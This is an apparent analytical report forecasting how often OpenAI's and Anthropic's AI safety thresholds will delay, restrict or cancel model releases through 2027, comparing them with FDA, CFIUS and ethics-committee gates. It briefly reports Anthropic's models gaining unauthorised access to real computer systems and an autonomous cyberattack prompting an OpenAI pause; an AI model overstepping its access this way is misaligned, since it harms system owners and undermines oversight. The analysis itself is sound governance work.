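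Both product quality and safety checks delayed Google's first Gemini model. In December 2023 The Information reported that Google had postponed launch events because the model handled some non-English questions poorly. Google released the smaller versions that month but held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024, saying it needed to finish its safety checks. Outsiders can't separate the two causes, and perhaps Google couldn't either, because extra weeks of testing also give engineers time to improve the product.

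These slips lasted from a few weeks to several months, about as long as the safety delays, so the length of a delay is little help in identifying its cause. Companies tend to announce and explain safety delays themselves, while delays over performance usually come out through journalists or missed promises. A company looks responsible when it stops for safety but slow when it stops because its model isn't good enough, so one with a weak model and a few safety concerns has a reason to talk about the safety concerns.

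### Publicity, undisclosed cases and missing dates

Several of the 2026 delays came at convenient times. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out on 11 September that Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with his staff as demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity. The company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training frees computing power that can serve customers. The need for computing power doesn't explain the September pause very well, since OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing the government website incidents, but it could have made the decision easier.

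Anthropic disclosed its delays less than two weeks after its stock market debut, in an essay that argued for new legislation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the resulting models anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public fake delay. A third pointed to other sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. Public information can't rule out the suspicion, but an invented delay seems unlikely because a listed company also takes a legal risk if it misleads investors about its plans. It is quite plausible that the delay was real but slowed Anthropic less than it sounded.

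Some cases are probably missing from the table. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public because the Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Anthropic mentioned its postponed launches only after the fact. If a company drops a model over safety early in development, before outsiders know about it, the decision may never become public. So kills are probably more common than one in 25. Failures to stop a model are just as hard to see, because a model that a company wrongly judges to be below a threshold looks the same from outside as one that is safely below it.

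The missing dates matter most for estimating how long the delays were. Only three of the ten stops have both a public planned date and either a known outcome or a new target. The delay was about three weeks for gpt-oss, roughly two to six weeks for the October upgrade to Astra, and six weeks or more for Anthropic's pretraining run. For the other seven, the public knows when a company made a statement and when it released something, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose both dates.

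## From base rates to a forecast for AI thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly declared four crossings of a new capability threshold since May 2025, and only the Astra crossing visibly slowed or limited a release. Four cases are too few to support a forecast on their own. The older gates provide many more cases, but they differ from AI thresholds and from one another, so a forecaster has to decide which to use and how much to trust them.

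### The gates side by side

Most of these figures are shares of the projects that reached each gate. The weapons row covers only programmes with a critical cost breach, and the product row covers projects that entered development. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Gate | Killed | Held | Usual delay | Conditional pass | Gatekeeper | Can the project's owner waive the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
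| Drug companies, late-stage trials | 54% (9% for safety) | – | – | – | The company | Rarely |
| FDA, new trials | Up to 4% | 9% | 111 days | – | Regulator | No |
| FDA, new drugs | Up to 26% | 50% | 435 days | – | Regulator | No |
| Company product development | At least half | – | – | – | Senior managers | Yes |
| Weapons cost breaches | 8% | Most, in part | – | Most | The Pentagon | Yes, by certifying to Congress |
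| Rocket countdowns | Under 1% | 33% | Often a day | None | Launch team | Yes |
| British ethics committees | 5% | 71% | Up to 60 days | 19% | Outside committee | No |
| US virus research panel | 1 of 4 | – | – | 3 of 4 | Funding agency | Partly |
| Foreign investment (CFIUS) | 6% | 55% | 91 days | 10% | Government committee | No |
| AI thresholds | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Up to 27 days | 4 of 4 | The company | Yes |

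For the FDA, the first column shows the share still stopped when the studies ended. The 60 days for ethics committees is a target. For foreign investment, 55% of notices went on to a second-stage investigation, and those cases lasted a median of 91 days.

Drug companies and manufacturers stop most of the projects they start, mainly because the products don't work or won't sell. Safety gates stop far fewer projects, usually fewer than one in ten, but they delay or change many more.

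### How similar each gate is to an AI threshold

Five features of an AI threshold probably affect how often it stops a model: it tests for danger rather than commercial merit, the model's owner decides the outcome, the owner can waive or rewrite the test, stopping means giving up something valuable, and added safeguards can often fix the problem. Each older gate scores 1 for a feature it shares, ½ for one it partly shares and 0 otherwise. The scores are judgements. The last column gives the share of projects that the gate stopped, held or changed, which is the closest available figure to a binding rate.

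| Gate | Tests for danger | Owner decides | Owner can waive or rewrite | Stopping is costly | Safeguards can fix it | Score out of 5 | Stopped, held or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US virus research panel | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 3½ | 100% |
| Weapons cost breaches | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3 | Up to 100% |
| Rocket countdowns | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Foreign investment (CFIUS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15% |
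| FDA, new trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2½ | 9% |
| British ethics committees | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2½ | 95% |
| Drug companies, late-stage trials | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | 9% |
| FDA, new drugs | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 2 | 50% |
| Company product development | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |

The virus research panel scores highest because it reviewed dangerous work and only advised the agency paying for it, but it reviewed just four projects. Weapons programmes match well on who decides and what a stop costs, although the test is only about money. Countdowns lose a point because a scrub costs so little, and foreign investment loses two because an outsider makes the decision. The drug companies' 9% includes only drugs stopped for safety.

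The rates for weapons programmes and ethics committees are probably too high, because they include some changes that were minor or would have happened anyway.

No older gate scores above 3½, so none is similar enough to stand in for an AI threshold on its own. The eight rates in the last column range from 9% to 100%. Their plain average is 51%, and their average weighted by similarity score is about 55%.

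### Reference class forecasting and its record

Forecasting from a table like this is called reference class forecasting, a formal version of the baseline prediction that Kahneman described. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg explains that forecasts for large projects go wrong because of optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect things to go well, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew their figures to win approval. A forecast based on past outcomes avoids both because it doesn't rely on the promoters' account of the project.

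Both problems could affect what AI companies predict about their own thresholds. A company may sincerely believe that it will stop when its policy requires it to, and it also benefits if governments and customers believe this.

The American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, after a study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that demand forecasts for public works were inaccurate. It advised planners never to rely on conventional forecasts alone. Flyvbjerg credits Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo with the underlying ideas. He says the method was first used in practice to estimate the cost of British transport projects such as the Edinburgh tram and London's £15 billion Crossrail.

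The Edinburgh tram opened in 2014, years late, on a shorter route and at about twice its early budget. Crossrail opened in 2022, more than three years late, and cost around £19 billion. Two bad outcomes don't refute the method, because it forecasts a range and any one project can land at the bad end. A few large projects also have enormous overruns, which an average hides. But official endorsement shows only that planners found the method convincing. Testing its accuracy would require comparing many such forecasts with what happened.

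The main objection is that the forecast can depend on which reference class is chosen. In the interview quoted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave the example of forecasting a film's success from either the director's previous films or other films of the same genre, and said there was no single right choice. There is no single right class for AI thresholds either. If a threshold works like a foreign investment review, it should bind about 15% of the time, and if it works like an ethics committee, about 95%.

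Part of this disagreement comes from what counts as a case. Most foreign deals that CFIUS reviews pose no danger, so its 15% rate is calculated mostly from harmless deals. Among only the deals where the review led to a stop or a condition, the companies or the president ended 9 of 24 (38%). A declared crossing of an AI threshold falls somewhere between these two groups. The company has found a dangerous ability, or can't rule one out, but the policy requires a stop only if the safeguards aren't ready.

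### The calculation

The quantity to estimate is the long-run share of crossings at which a threshold binds. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a share. Its two parameters, a and b, act as counts of imaginary past cases in which the threshold did and did not bind, respectively. The larger their total, the more weight the older gates get relative to the real AI cases.

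The average of the older gates is close to 50%, so a and b should be equal. Because the gates disagree so much, they deserve little weight, and a = 1 and b = 1 gives them the weight of two cases. After k binding cases in n crossings, the expected share is:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

One of the four crossings was visibly binding, meaning outsiders know that the company delayed, restricted or cancelled something. This gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 2/6, or 33%. The same distribution gives a 90% chance that the true share of visibly binding crossings is between 8% and 66%.

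The chance of at least one binding case in the next m crossings is 1 minus the chance that none of them binds:

1 − the product, for i from 0 to m − 1, of (b + n − k + i) / (a + b + n + i)

The probability that a threshold binds in at least one of three crossings is 1 − (4/6 × 5/7 × 6/8) = 64%. The fractions rise because each crossing that passes freely is evidence that thresholds rarely bind. If the share of crossings where a threshold binds were known to be exactly one-third, the probability would be 70%.

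It is reasonable to expect three more crossings by the end of 2027. The companies declared four in the 18 months or so after May 2025, and at that pace they would declare about three more in the following 13 months. OpenAI also has three thresholds that it hasn't yet declared crossed: Critical for biology and both levels for self-improvement.

### Forecast to the end of 2027

The forecasts below are this report's own calculations and judgements. They apply to each new threshold crossing that OpenAI or Anthropic declares by the end of 2027, including when the company says only that it can't rule a crossing out. A release counts as restricted if the company limits who can use the model or keeps some of its abilities from most users, so ordinary filters on dangerous requests don't count. A model counts as cancelled if it never gets a general release.

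The starting rate for each outcome comes from the older gates. Conditional passes range from 10% for foreign investment to more than 90% for weapons programmes, and average about 50% across the four gates that use them. The average is about 40% for delays of a week or more, 20% for delays of three months or more, and 10% for kills. Some of these averages involve guesswork because few sources report how many delays exceeded a given length.

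| Outcome | Rate at older gates | a | b | AI crossings so far | Calculated chance | Forecast | At least one in three crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible delay, limit or cancellation | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 40% | 72% |
| Restricted release | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 30% | 60% |
| Delay of a week or more | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 of 4 | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Delay of three months or more | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 of 4 | 7% | 8% | 19% |
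| Cancellation | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 of 4 | 3% | 4% | 10% |

The outcomes overlap, since a company can delay a model and then restrict it. The last column applies the same formula to the forecast, giving it the weight of six cases.

The forecast differs from the calculated chance because the counts don't include several reasons to expect more delays. The three crossings without a visible delay were at lower thresholds, and companies had time to prepare filters for them. Astra reached OpenAI's higher level, where development must halt under the company's framework, and two of OpenAI's three remaining thresholds are also at that level. Both companies stopped more releases in 2026 than in 2025.

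Restricted release is the exception, because two of OpenAI's remaining thresholds and one of Anthropic's concern AI that speeds up AI research. The main danger from such a model is the developer's own use of it, so limiting customers' access would do little to reduce that danger.

The one-week figure depends on a single uncertain case. If the warning delayed Astra by only a few days, the calculated chance falls from 30% to 13%. The forecast for delays of three months or more is low because no known release delay since May 2025 has lasted that long, and a rival could overtake the company in that time.

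The same method would have done moderately badly last time. In July 2026, after three crossings and no visible stops, it would have given the next crossing a 20% chance of binding ((1 + 0) / (2 + 3)). That crossing was Astra, and it did bind. A 20% event is not very surprising, but this one supports putting the forecast above the calculated figure.

### How much the assumptions matter

Each row below changes one part of the calculation behind the 33% forecast for any visible delay, limit or cancellation. The first three rows use different reference classes, the next two give a class the weight of ten cases instead of two, and the rest recount the AI cases.

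| Change | a | b | Binding / crossings | Chance per crossing | At least one in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 / 4 | 33% | 64% |
| Only the four most similar gates (62%) | 1.24 | 0.76 | 1 / 4 | 37% | 69% |
| Only foreign investment (15%) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1 / 4 | 22% | 47% |
| Only ethics committees (95%) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 / 4 | 48% | 81% |
| Foreign investment, weight of ten | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1 / 4 | 18% | 42% |
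| Ethics committees, weight of ten | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 / 4 | 75% | 97% |
| Claude Mythos Preview added | 1 | 1 | 2 / 5 | 43% | 76% |
| One more crossing hid a delay | 1 | 1 | 2 / 4 | 50% | 82% |
| Two undeclared crossings passed freely | 1 | 1 | 1 / 6 | 25% | 53% |
| Four crossings count as two | 1 | 1 | 0.5 / 2 | 38% | 67% |
| Prepared safeguards count as binding | 1 | 1 | 4 / 4 | 83% | 98% |

Changing the reference class moves the forecast from 22% to 48% if the base rate has the weight of two cases, and from 18% to 75% if it has the weight of ten. At the higher weight, the objection about the choice of class becomes very hard to answer, which is a good reason to keep the weight low and let new AI cases change the forecast quickly.

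The last row changes the estimate most because it changes the meaning of "binding". If OpenAI and Anthropic built their early filters only because their policies required it, all four thresholds were binding and the estimate rises to 83%. If they would have built the filters anyway, it stays at 33%. Outsiders can't tell which is true, so someone who believes thresholds work mainly by making companies prepare should treat the forecast as a minimum.

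Counting only threshold-triggered cases makes a bigger difference to the rate per release than to the rate per crossing. Of the 25 models that reached a release decision, safety concerns of any kind stopped or limited five, which gives (1 + 5) / (2 + 25), or 22% per release. A threshold stopped or limited one, which gives 2/27, or 7%. A customer waiting for the next model therefore has more reason to worry about the company's general caution, incidents and government requests than about its written thresholds. Mythos Preview is a borderline case, because Anthropic held it back over a dangerous ability that its policy didn't require it to act on. It is in the sample only because it was held back, so including it biases the estimate upwards.

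Undisclosed cases could raise or lower the estimate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate over whether to keep future ones inside the companies. A model that stays internal may never appear in a list of releases or declared crossings. It would count as a killed product, but the company could keep using it. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

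At least one stop should be added to the ten already counted. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, along with some higher-risk training, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Most of that training had resumed by 1 September. Incidents caused this pause too, so threshold crossings still account for one stop, now out of eleven known stops.

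### Dependence among a few firms

The formula treats the four crossings as independent draws from the same pool, but OpenAI made three of them, and its habits, staff and view of the competition affected all three. Counting the four as two independent cases raises the average only from 33% to 38%, but it widens the range of plausible values. OpenAI's large share of the crossings also means that one decision there could change the outcome of most future crossings at once.

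A stop can also have more than one cause. When OpenAI slowed development in August, it gave two reasons, the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) tied the pause to the break-in, while Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported both reasons. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have been less cautious with Astra, in which case the threshold's only visible success would be partly due to the incident.

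### Rewritten thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, all of which have a provision for updates. A company can therefore make its thresholds bind less often without violating its policy. Suppose a third of the next crossings happen under thresholds that companies have rewritten so that nothing has to stop, as is already the case with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If the others bind 40% of the time, the overall rate falls to about 27%.

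The number of crossings may also rise because tests are becoming too easy, which has little to do with danger. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, explains in the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that companies' safety arguments mostly rested on showing that models couldn't do something dangerous. METR spent months designing research tasks that would take a human expert eight hours, and models already performed about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Companies will therefore have to say more often that they can't rule out a dangerous ability. More crossings would then be based on weak evidence, and each would be less likely to stop a release.

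### Competition

Painter describes an escape clause in METR's original proposal for such policies. If a developer believes that the risk in the world is already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, it may continue, but it should notify the authorities, argue for state intervention and tell the public. Companies have adopted looser versions of the permission to continue. The clause would matter most after a rival releases a similar model, which usually takes months, so a three-month delay is much less likely than a three-week one.

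The burden of complying with a policy matters more to small developers. Painter mentions that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person described having to halt the whole team's work to build the security a policy required. The forecast covers only two large companies, so it would be a poor guide to such small firms. A small firm might be more likely to stop if it kept to its policy, but also more likely to abandon the policy.

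Experts tend to favour stopping when the question is abstract. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause together when one of them finds a dangerous capability, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts who agree with that statement could still disagree about whether a particular model's capabilities are sufficiently dangerous. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

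Stopping may hurt companies commercially less than they fear, at least when the delay is short. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026) records that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it disclosed the six-week delay to pretraining. Investors were also reacting to other news, including an essay that called for regulating the whole industry. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any sign of caution.

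### A legal gatekeeper

If a law let the government block a release, the FDA's record would become a more relevant reference class than the Pentagon's, and the typical delay would probably be longer.

Such a law is unlikely to take effect in time. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal power to veto frontier AI deployment before 2028. Support in Congress has grown since, but even if the SAFE AI Act passed now, most of its measures would not start until June 2028.

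If a legal gatekeeper made 70% of crossings binding and there were a 10% chance of having one throughout the period, the forecast would rise only from 40% to 43%. Informal pressure could matter sooner, since the government has already slowed one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build the next one. That would delay internal research, so most of its effect wouldn't appear in release dates.

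### Comparison with public forecasts

Public forecasts mostly concern pauses in training, which companies can make without crossing any threshold. Until 2026, forecasters were sceptical that companies would pause, and they were right. A Metaculus question from September 2023, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three. A stricter question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (Metaculus, 2024), asked about a pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026. The forecast was 2.5% in mid-2025 and 0.1% by October.

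Metaculus' *LLM training paused for dangerous capability?* is the closest match to a forecast per crossing. Its 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of a pause if a language model proved able to copy itself and survive online without human help before 2025, and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed the test in time, so nobody could score the first forecast. The 3% is far below the 40% here, but a pause in training is a much stronger response than a short delay or a restricted release.

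Kalshi ran a prediction market on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind would pause development or training of any model for safety reasons. In June 2026 its price implied a 13% chance of a pause before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. In August, OpenAI disclosed a pause that seems to fit the market's terms, so the sceptics appear to have been wrong. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% in May, but it also counted delayed product releases and had only three traders.

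Prices then jumped. On 10 October, two weeks after OpenAI began its second pause, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that traders gave Anthropic alone a 40% chance of pausing training within three weeks. Like the July backtest, the jump suggests that forecasters who rely on a quiet record react late to the first stop, and perhaps too strongly after it. The beta calculation changes more gradually. The calculated chance is now 33%, and it will rise to 43% if the next declared crossing binds or fall to 29% if the crossing doesn't.
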